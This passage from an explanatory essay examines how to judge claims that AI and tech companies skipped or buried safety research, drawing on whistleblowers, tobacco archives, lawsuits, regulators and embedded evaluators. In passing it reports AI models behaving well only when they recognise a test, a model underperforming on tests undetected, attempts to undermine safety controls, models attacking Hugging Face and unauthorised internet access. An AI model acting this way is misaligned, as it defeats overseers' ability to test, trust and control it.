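The executives' reported answer also suggests that they were motivated by worry about a deadline, which is an ordinary reason for not measuring something. It doesn't suggest that they feared what monitoring would reveal. The employees spoke anonymously because they were not authorised to talk, so readers can't judge their positions and have to rely on the newspaper's checks. The Times disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. The lawsuit is a reason to want the messages published in full, but it doesn't make them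 less genuine.

### Critics who describe a culture

David Robinson probably knew more than almost anyone about which safety tests OpenAI ran. He spent three and a half years at the company and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* adds that he helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. After leaving, he criticised the company in an October 2026 essay for The Atlantic.

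Robinson wrote that OpenAI was sprinting from one launch to the next and "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he objects to a habit of releasing models and fixing problems as they emerge, and that he wants AI companies to learn from nuclear engineering and aviation. Neither these three accounts nor Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* mentions a test that OpenAI should have run and didn't.

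Robinson may have known of missing tests that he didn't mention. An essay about culture isn't meant to list them, so it fails one of Lange's conditions for an argument from silence. He may also have thought such details were confidential. But despite his seniority, his essay isn't evidence that OpenAI skipped a particular test.

Robinson warned that current tests can't guarantee how a model will behave after release. One reason, according to Engadget, is that a model may recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. If so, running the same test more often wouldn't supply the missing evidence. He called for "new science" to keep increasingly powerful systems under control when they act on their own. That implies some of the necessary research can't be done yet, which counts against accusing OpenAI of choosing to skip it. It could still support a complaint that the company released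 models before anyone could measure the risk.

OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. That reply addresses Robinson's charge of haste but not whether the tests work.

An earlier critic, former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, was more specific about research. He told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish work on the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. His complaint mainly concerns unreported evidence, because research has to be done before anyone can try to publish it. Some researchers may have responded by choosing safer subjects, which would leave evidence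 uncollected, but he would need to point to a study that someone gave up to establish that.

### Who speaks and what they leave out

Confidentiality agreements can make a well-informed witness sound vague. Someone who has promised not to discuss internal projects may feel free to say that a company is careless, but not that it cancelled a named study in a particular month. Outsiders need that kind of detail to check the claim. A general complaint may therefore come from someone who knows a great deal, as well as from someone who knows very little. It helps to find out what a witness has signed before treating a lack of detail as a weakness.

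Such agreements and the fear of losing a job also make other employees' silence harder to interpret. If a thousand people could safely contradict a whistleblower and none did, their silence would somewhat support the whistleblower's account, but it supports neither side if they could lose their jobs for speaking. Grassley told the hearing that he had written to OpenAI in 2024, and to Meta in 2025, with concerns that they had tried to silence whistleblowers. Savage said Meta made her feel that she was risking her job by pressing to study harm to children, and Sattizahn said its lawyers had threatened both of their jobs.

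Employees who speak out are not a typical sample. Researchers whose companies approved every study they proposed have little reason to contact a senator. If a company employs 500 researchers and refuses studies by five of them, the public may hear from all five and none of the others. Anonymous interviews with developers have the same problem, although the interviewer at least chooses whom to approach. Testimony can therefore prove that a company refused a study, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens.

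Public resignations select people in a similar way. In February 2026 Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, announced in a New York Times guest essay that she was leaving. longform.social's *Why are AI leaders fleeing?* (2026) describes her as one of a stream of senior researchers and safety staff who had resigned publicly from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and other companies within a couple of weeks. Several departures close together may show that concern is spreading, or that each resignation made the next one easier. Either way, a resignation is evidence about missing research only if the person leaving describes research that wasn't done.

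Even a candid employee sees only part of a large company. Sattizahn says that Meta kept its most sensitive research in closed groups and made it hard for researchers to share data between teams. If he is right, that weakens the assumption that he and Savage would have known if someone had measured the harm to children. While Savage was investigating harm in VR, a researcher at Facebook showed her a thorough document on the bullying of children there, then asked her not to share it or tell anyone where she had got it. Without that conversation, she might have said in good faith that no such document existed.

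For this reason, insiders are more reliable when they say a company refused a study than when they say nobody ever did one. Savage could know that Meta cancelled Project Horton from being involved in that one decision, but she would have needed to see the work of every team and contractor to know that nobody at Meta had studied the same question. She also left in 2023, so her knowledge stops there, although she says some of the other whistleblowers still work at Meta.

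Legal protection could bring forward witnesses who now stay silent, but its effect depends on what it covers. Grassley mentioned his work on the False Claims Act, which deals with fraud against the government, and on a programme for people who report unpaid tax. He also said he had introduced a bipartisan bill to protect whistleblowers in the AI industry. Sattizahn believed Meta was breaking a children's privacy law, but an employee who reveals that an AI company skipped a safety test, or chose not to investigate a question, may not be reporting any breach of the law. For uncollected evidence, it therefore matters whether a whistleblower law protects people who report a danger or only those who report a crime.

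## What internal records and outside inspections can establish

Emails, budgets and meeting notes from the time could help to show why Meta cancelled Project Horton.

Suppose a company researcher proposes a study in March, with a method and a price. In April a manager turns it down, writing that the result would be hard to defend in court, and copies the reply to two vice-presidents. The proposal is evidence that someone thought of the question and believed the company could study it. The reply proves the refusal and gives a reason, and the list of recipients shows who knew. The reply's date also rules out later events, such as a budget cut in June, as the reason for the refusal.

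Company records are rarely this complete. A manager who worries about lawsuits may cite the budget in an email and give the real reason over the phone. Records are therefore stronger evidence that a company decided against a study than of why it did.

### What the tobacco papers show

Early in 1968, Helmut Wakeham, Philip Morris's director of research, asked the company's chief of US operations to approve biological research on its own cigarettes. The public wiki page *Need for Biological Research by Philip Morris Research and Development*, on SourceWatch, quotes the memo. Wakeham wanted the company to have its own data "to counteract conclusions drawn from" public health studies. He also believed some major companies were increasing their biological research "in spite of previous arrangements within the tobacco industry".

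This is good evidence that the companies had some arrangement to limit such research, because Wakeham was writing privately to a senior colleague and mentioned it only in passing, to argue for something else. But he doesn't set out the terms in that sentence or explain why anyone agreed to them.

Those details come mostly from later interpretation. SourceWatch's *Gentleman's Agreement* describes an informal deal among the largest American manufacturers and British American Tobacco not to test the biological effects of cigarettes in-house or compete over whose were least harmful. Its account of the motive comes from the government lawyers who sued the industry in 1999, who argued that the companies wanted, in part, to avoid having to answer publicly for the diseases that smoking causes. This is an inference by one side in a lawsuit, though it may well be right. SourceWatch is also inconsistent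 about the agreement, calling it "rumored" on one page and treating it as fact on the other.

The government's lawyers also went through company papers by date. One Department of Justice document from the case has sections on a 1958 report about a visit to the United States and Canada, a February 1964 memo by Wakeham about the Surgeon General's report on smoking, and his 1968 memo. Wakeham had therefore known the official case against cigarettes for about four years when he asked for the research. These dates can't show what the executives who had agreed to the arrangement believed.

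An agreement to avoid in-house research also doesn't mean the evidence was never collected. According to *The Toxic Effects of Cigarette Additives. Philip Morris' Project Mix Reconsidered*, a study of the industry's papers, tobacco companies had been doing animal research since at least the 1960s, partly to find and remove the chemicals that caused cancer. By the 1980s Philip Morris was routinely running toxicity tests on rodents, using methods it developed at institutes in Germany and Belgium. Someone who searched only the company's American laboratories could have missed the research done abroad and concluded that it didn't exist.

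### How Project Mercury began and stopped

In 2020, Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, a study of how people felt after they stopped using Facebook. *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), a Reuters story republished by Insurance Journal, quotes Meta's internal documents on the result. People who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the research and did not publish the findings, which became public in November 2025 through a lawsuit that US school districts had brought against Meta and other social media companies.

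Unlike Project Horton, this study ran and produced a result, so it is unreported evidence. But Legal Reader reports that Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told critics it was only a pilot for a larger, multi-stage study. If so, the later stages are uncollected evidence, and the question of motive applies mainly to them.

Stone said the pilot could not separate the effects of Facebook from people's beliefs about it. In a drug trial, researchers can give half the patients a dummy pill, but people who quit Facebook know they have quit. Those who already think it is bad for them may report feeling better for that reason alone. According to Stone, Meta had designed the study to avoid this problem and stopped it after finding that the pilot had not done so.

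This is a weakness in such studies, and Stone doesn't seem to have invented it for the lawsuit. According to Fast Company South Africa, the school districts' filing shows staff arguing over whether the "existing media narrative" about Meta had influenced the findings. Carrier Management (2025) quotes one researcher who insisted the study did show a causal effect on social comparison.

The data could help settle the argument if Meta asked participants beforehand what they expected. Stone's explanation would look strong if only those who expected to feel better did so, and weak if people who expected no change improved just as much. Even if he is right about the pilot, a flawed design is a reason to try another one, and one project's records can't show whether Meta did.

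The exact wording of one message in the filing affects what it can establish. Carrier Management describes an employee worrying that silence about negative findings would resemble the tobacco industry's conduct. Newsio quotes more of the message, which begins, "If the results are bad and we don't publish and they leak". The "if" suggests that the employee may not have seen the results yet. In that case, the message shows that someone foresaw Meta withholding bad results, but not that anyone had decided to. The date of the message would help to settle whether the employee had seen the results.

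### What wilful blindness requires

To prove strategic non-collection, an accuser has to show what someone believed and why they acted. American courts face a similar problem when a law applies only to people who knew some fact and the accused deliberately avoided learning it. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts can treat the accused as having known it.

In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court set out two requirements for wilful blindness. The accused must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must deliberately act to avoid learning of it. The Court intended these requirements to exclude people who were only reckless or negligent. The doctrine comes from criminal law, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011), *Global-Tech* was the first time the Court had applied it to a civil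 patent case.

The case involved Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company that copied a deep fryer on which the French firm SEB held a US patent. Pentalpha had bought its sample in Hong Kong, where the fryer carried no US patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, but did not tell him it had copied the SEB fryer. The US Supreme Court held that the evidence was enough to find Pentalpha wilfully blind.

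Pentalpha appeared to be investigating patents while withholding the fact its lawyer most needed. An AI developer would do something similar if it commissioned a safety test of its chatbot but excluded the long conversations in which staff had already seen it fail.

A company that never gets around to a study is harder to accuse of wilful blindness, because the Court decided that deliberate indifference to a known risk was not enough. A developer that has heard its chatbot may harm some users, and does nothing about it, may be negligent without being wilfully blind. Cancelling an approved study and agreeing with competitors not to test are both deliberate actions. If Sattizahn's account is true, Meta's removal of his survey questions comes close to meeting both requirements.

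The belief has to belong to the person who made the decision. If the managers who stopped Project Mercury sincerely thought the pilot had measured only people's expectations, they did not believe that harm was highly probable, even if their own researcher did. A message from those managers would be better evidence than any number of messages from staff who disagreed with them.

The legal test is only a guide to proving motive, and it doesn't oblige anyone to run a study. It also fits patents better than health research, because a patent search will usually find a patent that exists, while a study of harm may be inconclusive. A manager could believe a product was harmful and honestly think a particular study would fail to detect the harm.

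### What lawsuits bring out

In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Each side can also send written questions that the other must answer under oath.

Finding nothing in a company's internal records is much stronger evidence that it never ran a study than finding nothing in its published work. Suppose 95% of a company's studies leave some internal record, such as a contract or a data file, and a search finds 90% of the records that exist. By Wallach's formula, and ignoring stray traces, the search is about 6.9 times as likely to find nothing if the company never ran the study as if it did. A reader who started at even odds would then be about 87% confident that there was no study. In the earlier example of a company that publishes one study in five, finding nothing in a perfect search of its publications would raise that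 confidence only to about 56%.

Deletion weakens the inference quickly. If the company had deleted half of those records before the search, the reader's confidence would fall to about 64%. If it had deleted only the records of worrying studies, an empty search would be good evidence that no reassuring study existed, but almost no evidence about whether a worrying one did.

A refused proposal often leaves fewer records than a finished study. It may exist only as two emails or a conversation in a corridor, so outsiders can fail to find a refusal even in a company that deletes nothing.

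Some archives are too large to read in full, so researchers have to rely on search terms. The tobacco lawsuits released so many papers that one library now holds over 14 million. For *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing*, researchers searched it over four months, starting with terms such as "public housing" and adding others as they went. They found 3,000 documents and examined 300 of them. If they had missed an important term, such as a project's code name, they could have wrongly concluded that a document didn't exist.

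The public also tends to see the documents that lawyers have chosen to quote. The Department of Justice (2003) presented its tobacco papers in proposed findings, which set out the conclusions one side wants the judge to reach. Stone made a similar complaint about Project Mercury in a post that Firstpost (2025) reproduces, pointing to a writer's admission that everything in a thread about the case relied on the "plaintiffs' context".

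Attorney-client privilege, which lets a company withhold confidential legal advice, can make it especially hard to learn why evidence was never collected. Savage says Meta's lawyers often rejected studies. If a lawyer advised against a study in a confidential email, that email may be the only record of the reason, and Meta might not have to hand it over. Privilege generally protects the advice but not the underlying facts, so plaintiffs could still establish that the study never took place.

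Lawsuits are also slow. Five years passed between Project Mercury and the unredacted filings, and more than 30 between Wakeham's memo and the government's lawsuit. An AI company may have retired a model long before a court sees records about its testing. However, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Discovery in that case could include the emails in which two employees warned executives about poor monitoring.

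### What Congress and regulators can ask

A legislative inquiry can get an answer sooner, but the answer depends heavily on what legislators ask. According to Carrier Management, the school districts allege that Meta told Congress it had no ability to quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. The districts call this a lie because of Project Mercury. The statement would be literally true if the study included too few teenage girls to support a conclusion about them, or if Meta thought the study's method was worthless. If Congress had asked for a list of every study Meta had started on the subject, including abandoned ones, the company would have had to name Project Mercury or omit it from a list that someone could check.

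Committees can demand documents as well as answers. If they accept only a letter, they get a summary the company wrote, often with its lawyers' help. The company may never have to claim privilege, because nobody has asked for the legal advice behind the letter. A company can also answer accurately from its current files after deleting the old ones.

Regulators can ask more exact questions. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies that offer chatbots to the public to explain how they measure harm to children and teenagers. The FTC said it wanted to know what steps, "if any", the companies had taken to evaluate safety, wording that lets a company report that it took none.

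Several questions in the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) could help to separate uncollected evidence from unreported evidence:

- how the company decided which harms to monitor before it released the product
- all research on a possible link between the product and any harm, with the title, the people responsible, the findings, and the dates when it started and finished
- which methods of checking users' ages the company considered, and why it rejected any of them
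- all documents about concerns that employees or contractors raised about harm

Asking for both dates is a good way to find a study like Project Mercury, which would have a beginning but no proper end. The broad definition of research covers interviews, data analyses and studies by outsiders that the company has obtained, so a company can't leave out a result by calling it something less formal.

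A company official must swear to the report, and the FTC warns of penalties for false ones. A sworn report of no research on some harm is therefore much stronger evidence than an empty page on a website. But the official relies on the company's records and other material it holds, and may sincerely swear that there was no study if someone has deleted all trace of it. The order also instructs companies not to search separately incorporated affiliates for information. However, they must name anyone else who holds information they need for a full answer, which could lead the FTC to reports kept by a contractor.

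The order requires companies to explain why they rejected safety measures and methods of checking age, but it doesn't directly require them to disclose proposed studies that they refused. Those studies might still appear among employees' concerns or in the account of how the company chose which harms to monitor. Asking companies for every research proposal on user harm, with the decision and the reason, would be a more reliable way to find them.

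The FTC can check privilege claims better than an informal inquiry can. Companies may withhold privileged documents, but they must list each one in enough detail for the agency to judge the claim. An entry for a lawyer's email about a proposed study would at least reveal that the email exists.

The public may learn much less than the FTC does. The agency reports confidential commercial information only in aggregate or without names, so it might announce that three of the seven companies had never studied a harm without naming them.

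### What evaluators inside AI companies can see

All these methods recover evidence after the fact, but an evaluator working inside an AI company could watch decisions about testing as people make them, before anyone has a reason to delete the record.

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators into their companies. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic said these "embedded evaluators" would have access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

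Earlier outside reviews had been much narrower. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June under a confidentiality agreement and disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post (METR, 2026). Reviewers also tended to start from claims a company had already made. In May, for example, METR (2026) concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of problems with the sample size and wording of a staff survey. Such a review can show that a study is weak, but it may not reveal which studies the company never ran.

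In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

OpenAI announced four pilots the following month in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms vary a good deal, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and the evaluators' own announcements.

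| Evaluator | What it examines | A limit on what it can find or publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine safety controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what staff tell it |
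| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Covers one run, with a second assessment still under discussion |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI keeps internal |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

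Transluce's assignment is the closest to a search for uncollected evidence. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the team will review the scope of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce may notice if OpenAI has no test for some kind of deception, but six weeks is a short time to establish that no other team has one. Transluce will also learn how test results affect model release decisions only if a planned follow-up goes ahead in 2027.

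Zvi points out that none of the OpenAI pilots is designed to check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. An evaluator could therefore finish its work without asking whether OpenAI had run every test its framework requires.

The evaluators at OpenAI also can't read staff messages on Slack, the company's internal chat service. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that this was a glaring omission, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of the story. If an engineer proposes a test and gets a discouraging reply, the exchange may well be on Slack. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before it talks in depth with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of access, that evaluators can ask to speak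 to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

An employee who remembers a cancelled study may therefore be able to tell Apollo about it even if Apollo cannot publish what it learned. If OpenAI refuses to confirm what the employee said, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe the limits of Apollo's work essential. Readers would then know that something was missing from the report, though perhaps not that it was a study.

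Time and the volume of records also limit what an inspection can establish. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at the company. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Failing to find a record in such a search is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

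Companies also choose their evaluators. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first, although the two already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

METR's access at Anthropic comes closest to what an outsider would need to confirm that no study exists, but METR could report only that it found none in the systems open to it. If an Anthropic lawyer had advised against a study in a privileged memo, METR would not be allowed to read the memo.

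## When a suspicion of missing evidence cannot be refuted

A critic could fairly say that METR might miss a study recorded only in a privileged memo, because METR's terms of access set that limit before anyone looked. But a suspicion cannot be refuted if nothing Anthropic did could count against it. For example, a critic might say that if Anthropic publishes nothing about a risk, it is concealing something; if it publishes a reassuring study, it must have picked that one and held back others; and if it denies having others, the denial is part of the cover-up.

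Probability theory shows what is wrong with this. Let $H$ be the suspicion that a company hid a bad result, and $E$ the publication of a study. The critic's confidence in $H$ beforehand must equal the average of their confidence after publication and after silence, weighted by how likely each is:

$$P(H) = P(E)\,P(H \mid E) + P(\text{not } E)\,P(H \mid \text{not } E)$$

Suppose a critic is 40% confident in a suspicion and thinks the company is equally likely to publish or stay silent. If silence would raise that confidence to 50%, publication must lower it to 30%. The critic can't consistently say that both would raise it. It is consistent to say that neither would change it, but then the critic can't cite the company's silence as evidence. Anyone judging a company that never publishes was in this position in the earlier Bayesian example.

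The same applies to denials. Suppose 95% of companies with a hidden result would deny having one, and every company without one would too. A denial would then lower a 50% suspicion to just under 49%. That is very weak evidence of innocence, but a denial could be evidence of guilt only if innocent companies were less likely than guilty ones to issue it.

### How a suspicion absorbs contrary evidence

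In *Of Conspiracy Theories* (1999), the philosopher Brian Keeley defines a conspiracy theory as an explanation of an event by the secret actions of a small group. A claim that a few managers buried a safety test fits that definition. Conspiracy theories in this sense can be true, and Keeley gives Watergate as an example of a real conspiracy.

Conspiracy theories are the only kind of theory Keeley knows of whose believers treat evidence against the theory as evidence for it. The more evidence the authorities produce against the theory, the more a believer points out how badly they want everyone to accept the official story. *The warped epistemology of conspiracy theories* (Blog of the APA, 2020) adds that these theories predict a lack of supporting evidence, so that lack can't refute them.

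Critics often object that such theories are unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could show them to be wrong. Keeley thinks this is the wrong objection. Physicists can assume that neutrinos aren't trying to avoid detection, but Richard Nixon was trying to mislead investigators. If the investigators had insisted on a strictly falsifiable theory, they might have given up before uncovering Watergate. Investigators of companies can face the same problem. If Sattizahn's account of the deleted interview in Germany is accurate, an inspector who later found no recording would be wrong to conclude that nobody had made one.

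Keeley objects to the growing distrust that a theory needs when nobody finds good evidence for it. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, some people suspected that agents of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms had known of the plot, failed to stop it and covered this up. The FBI investigated and reported no such cover-up, so believers had to include the FBI in the conspiracy. The press didn't expose a cover-up either, so they had to include some journalists too. Each addition makes the theory less plausible, and someone who distrusts every institution that gathers facts has little basis for believing anything.

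Cardiff University's *Conspiracy theories and their epistemology* distinguishes using a conspiracy to explain an event from using one to explain away evidence. Suppose a critic thinks there is a 40% chance that a developer hid a test. Outside evaluators then look for the test and find nothing, and the critic says the developer must have corrupted them. If a developer that had hidden a test would have had a 5% chance of corrupting the evaluators, the chance that this developer did both was only 2%. A much more likely explanation is that the evaluators couldn't see the relevant files, which other people can check against the evaluators' terms of access.

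Suspicions often start with a small oddity, such as a test that appears in one system card but not in the next. Keeley calls these oddities "errant data". Scientists have made discoveries by investigating them, but he points out that even the best theory won't fit all the available data, because some of the data are wrong. A safety report as long as the one for Gemini 4 Argon will probably contain a few unexplained gaps even if nobody hid anything.

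### Whether someone would have talked

People often dismiss a suspicion of concealment by saying that someone would have talked. Keeley himself finds it implausible that nobody at the BATF in Oklahoma would have told even a lover or relative. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a secret should last:

$$L = 1 - e^{-t\left[1-(1-p)^N\right]}$$

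Here $N$ is the number of people who know the secret, $p$ is the chance that any one of them exposes it in a given year, and $L$ is the chance that it has come out after $t$ years. Grimes estimated $p$ from three secrets that were exposed, assuming that each had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out.

| Secret | People counted | Years kept | Leaks per million people per year |
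|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, an internet surveillance programme at the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes used the lowest rate, which favors the conspirators. Even at that rate, if all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 had known that the Moon landings were fake, the secret would have had a 95% chance of being exposed within 3.7 years. For the chance of exposure to stay below 5% over ten years, no more than about 1,250 people could know a secret.

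These results depend heavily on the leak rate. At the FBI rate, the ten-year limit falls from about 1,250 people to 21. A secret shared by 5,000 people would have a 10% chance of coming out within five years at the lowest rate and a 97% chance at the highest.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes estimated the leak rate only from secrets that came out. Nobody can count the ones that didn't, so the true rate could be lower. Grimes acknowledges this possible bias but thinks his generous assumptions more than make up for it.

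Hagen also objects to counting an organisation's entire staff as people who know its secret. NASA might have been able to fake a landing with only a few hundred people aware of it. If Grimes had overcounted by the same factor everywhere, the errors would nearly cancel out, because fewer people knowing about PRISM would mean a higher leak rate per person. But the factor probably varies a lot. With 300 people and Grimes's lowest rate, a fake landing would have only about a 6% chance of being exposed in 50 years. Hagen mentions a better argument against the hoax: Soviet astronomers tracked the mission and would have had a strong motive to expose a fake.

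Grimes assumes that a single leak is enough to end a secret. Hagen gives several examples in which it wasn't. Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, described the company's cooperation with the NSA in 2006, seven years before Edward Snowden exposed PRISM with documentary proof. Peter Buxtun tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded in 1972, even though researchers had been publishing articles about it in medical journals. Some of Hagen's other examples, such as a disputed allegation that US scientists hid a link between a vaccine and autism, are weaker because people may have dismissed the claims for being false.

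Hagen also claims to have a simple proof that the analysis is invalid, but the error it identifies has little effect on the results. Grimes counted the Tuskegee secret from 1947, on the grounds that the study became unethical only once penicillin was available. Hagen rightly replies that the researchers had deceived the men since 1932, and that ethics has no bearing on how long people kept the secret. Counting 40 years instead of 25 reduces the lowest leak rate to about 2.6 per million, and a faked Moon landing would then stay secret for about 4.6 years instead of 3.7.

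Grimes made a separate mathematical mistake. In his original formula, the chance that a secret had already come out could fall as conspirators died, which is impossible. Five weeks after publication, *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the formula for cases where the number of conspirators changes. His main results assumed a constant number, so the mistake didn't affect them. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* uses the corrected version and states that the model is "memoryless", meaning that the chance of a leak doesn't depend on how long people have already kept the secret. That assumption may not fit a company whose employees become freer to speak after they leave.

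The model is most useful against suspected cover-ups that would need thousands of people to cooperate, such as a claim that every AI company, evaluator and regulator is hiding the same danger. It gives little reason to dismiss a claim about one study at one company. If 20 people know about a withheld result, the chance that one of them exposes it within five years is about 2%, even at the FBI rate.

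### Why most undone studies are not missing

Even if everyone agrees that nobody ran a study, a critic who calls it missing has to explain why it should exist. A developer that wanted to test 20 risks in 50 languages, for ten age groups and five versions of a model, would have to run 50,000 tests. Most of those tests will never be run, and few people would want them to be. The critic's reason might be that the developer promised the test, that rivals ran it, or that many people are exposed to the hazard.

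The critic doesn't have to show that anyone decided against the test. As Frickel and Vincent argued about New Orleans, research can be systematically neglected without anyone intending it. Gaudet likewise counts a gap as latent non-knowledge whether or not scientists meant to leave the research out of their plans.

One objection is that this makes neglect too easy to allege. If neglect can be unintentional, proof that everyone acted in good faith doesn't refute the allegation, and a critic could say that any of the 50,000 tests had been neglected.

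Frickel gives a partial answer in a passage that Gaudet quotes, where he asks researchers to identify the specific mechanisms that produce absences. A proposed mechanism implies that gaps will appear in some places and not in others, so it can turn out to be wrong, as Frickel's own expectation about soil testing in New Orleans did.

Gaudet also draws on the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who warned that the function something serves doesn't explain how it came about. A company may benefit from not knowing whether its chatbot makes people dependent on it. It would benefit just as much if nobody there had ever thought of the question, so the benefit can't show that a manager blocked a study.

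### Conditions for a refutable claim

Keeley gives no precise point at which a suspicion requires too much distrust. Hagen quotes his conclusion that the best people can do is follow a theory over time and reach some consensus. Critics can make this easier by committing themselves to five things when they make a claim:

1. **Name the measurement.** The claim should specify the developer, the model, the period and what someone should have measured, so that two people would agree on whether a given document contains it.
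2. **Show that it was feasible at the time.** A rival's test, an earlier test by the same developer, or an estimate of the cost can do this.
3. **Say where a record would appear, and search there.** Listing the places and search terms allows other people to repeat the search and notice what it missed.
4. **State in advance what would refute the claim.** After the evidence arrives, it is too easy to find something wrong with it.
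5. **Prove motive separately.** Evidence that a study doesn't exist is not evidence that someone feared the result.

The reviewers in the magnesium example met the fourth condition by choosing a category for each gap, so the trialists' replies could prove them wrong.

### A claim that passes and one that fails

AI21 Labs published estimates of its energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Suppose a critic claims that the company could have produced new estimates and didn't.

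This claim specifies a developer, a year and two quantities. The 2024 estimates are good evidence of feasibility, although the range for emissions was very wide. Any new figure would probably appear in the company's report to the Foundation Model Transparency Index or in its model documentation, but the index's researchers found none.

The critic can also say what would refute the claim. An internal estimate from AI21 Labs dated 2025 would show that the evidence was collected but not reported. A new estimate might not have been feasible if the company had moved its work to a data centre whose owner wouldn't share electricity readings. The claim would also fail if the company had trained no new model and so had nothing new to measure.

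A claim that passes the conditions is testable but may still be false. The search supports the narrower claim that AI21 Labs stopped reporting these figures, and nobody has shown that it stopped calculating them. There is also no evidence of motive. The company was among the three highest scorers in the 2025 index, which makes a general policy of secrecy less likely.

The charge that AI laboratories hide bad results specifies no laboratory, test or period, so nobody can check whether a test was feasible or decide where to look for it. The word "hide" also implies a motive.

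Some laboratory has probably hidden a bad result at some time, and no one could refute that charge without reading every record at every laboratory. The stronger charge, that laboratories hide all their bad results, is false, because OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. Someone who doesn't specify which charge they mean can defend the weaker one by pointing to a single case and then go on talking as if companies never published bad news.

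When OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, it said it was still studying how persuasive its models were. A critic could make the more specific charge that those studies have since produced results that OpenAI hasn't published. OpenAI could refute this by pointing to a publication that contains all of them. It could also show that the studies ended without a result, which Transluce might be able to confirm while reviewing the company's tests for manipulation.

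### When people assume that they would have heard

It is also a mistake to assume that any serious harm would already be known. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg put this reasoning in the title of a 2011 chapter, *If that were true I would have heard about it by now*. But the reasoning is often sound. Someone who has seen no news of a plane crash in central London this morning can be confident there wasn't one, because thousands of people would have noticed and reported it.

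McGrew's method also works for less visible harms. The three probabilities are then that somebody looks for the harm, that they publish what they find, and that their findings reach the public. If each probability is 95%, hearing nothing should lower a person's belief that the harm exists from 50% to about 12%, but if each is 50%, only to about 47%.

Some harms are almost impossible to notice without a study. Suppose ten million people use a chatbot, and 5% of them would have become depressed in a given year anyway. If the chatbot raises that to 5.5%, it causes 50,000 extra cases, which doctors and families couldn't tell apart from the other 500,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, researchers would need to compare about 31,000 users with 31,000 similar people who didn't use it.

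Whistleblowers can't reveal the results of a study that was never done. In Grimes's formula, if nobody knows the result, $N$ is zero and the chance of exposure stays at zero. Employees might still reveal that the company decided against a study, as Savage did with Project Horton, but the public wouldn't learn from that whether the product was harmful.

Companies can also overlook harmful behaviour in their own records, as OpenAI did with its models' unauthorised internet access. Someone who trusted the company to know about such incidents would have been wrong, even if everyone there was honest.

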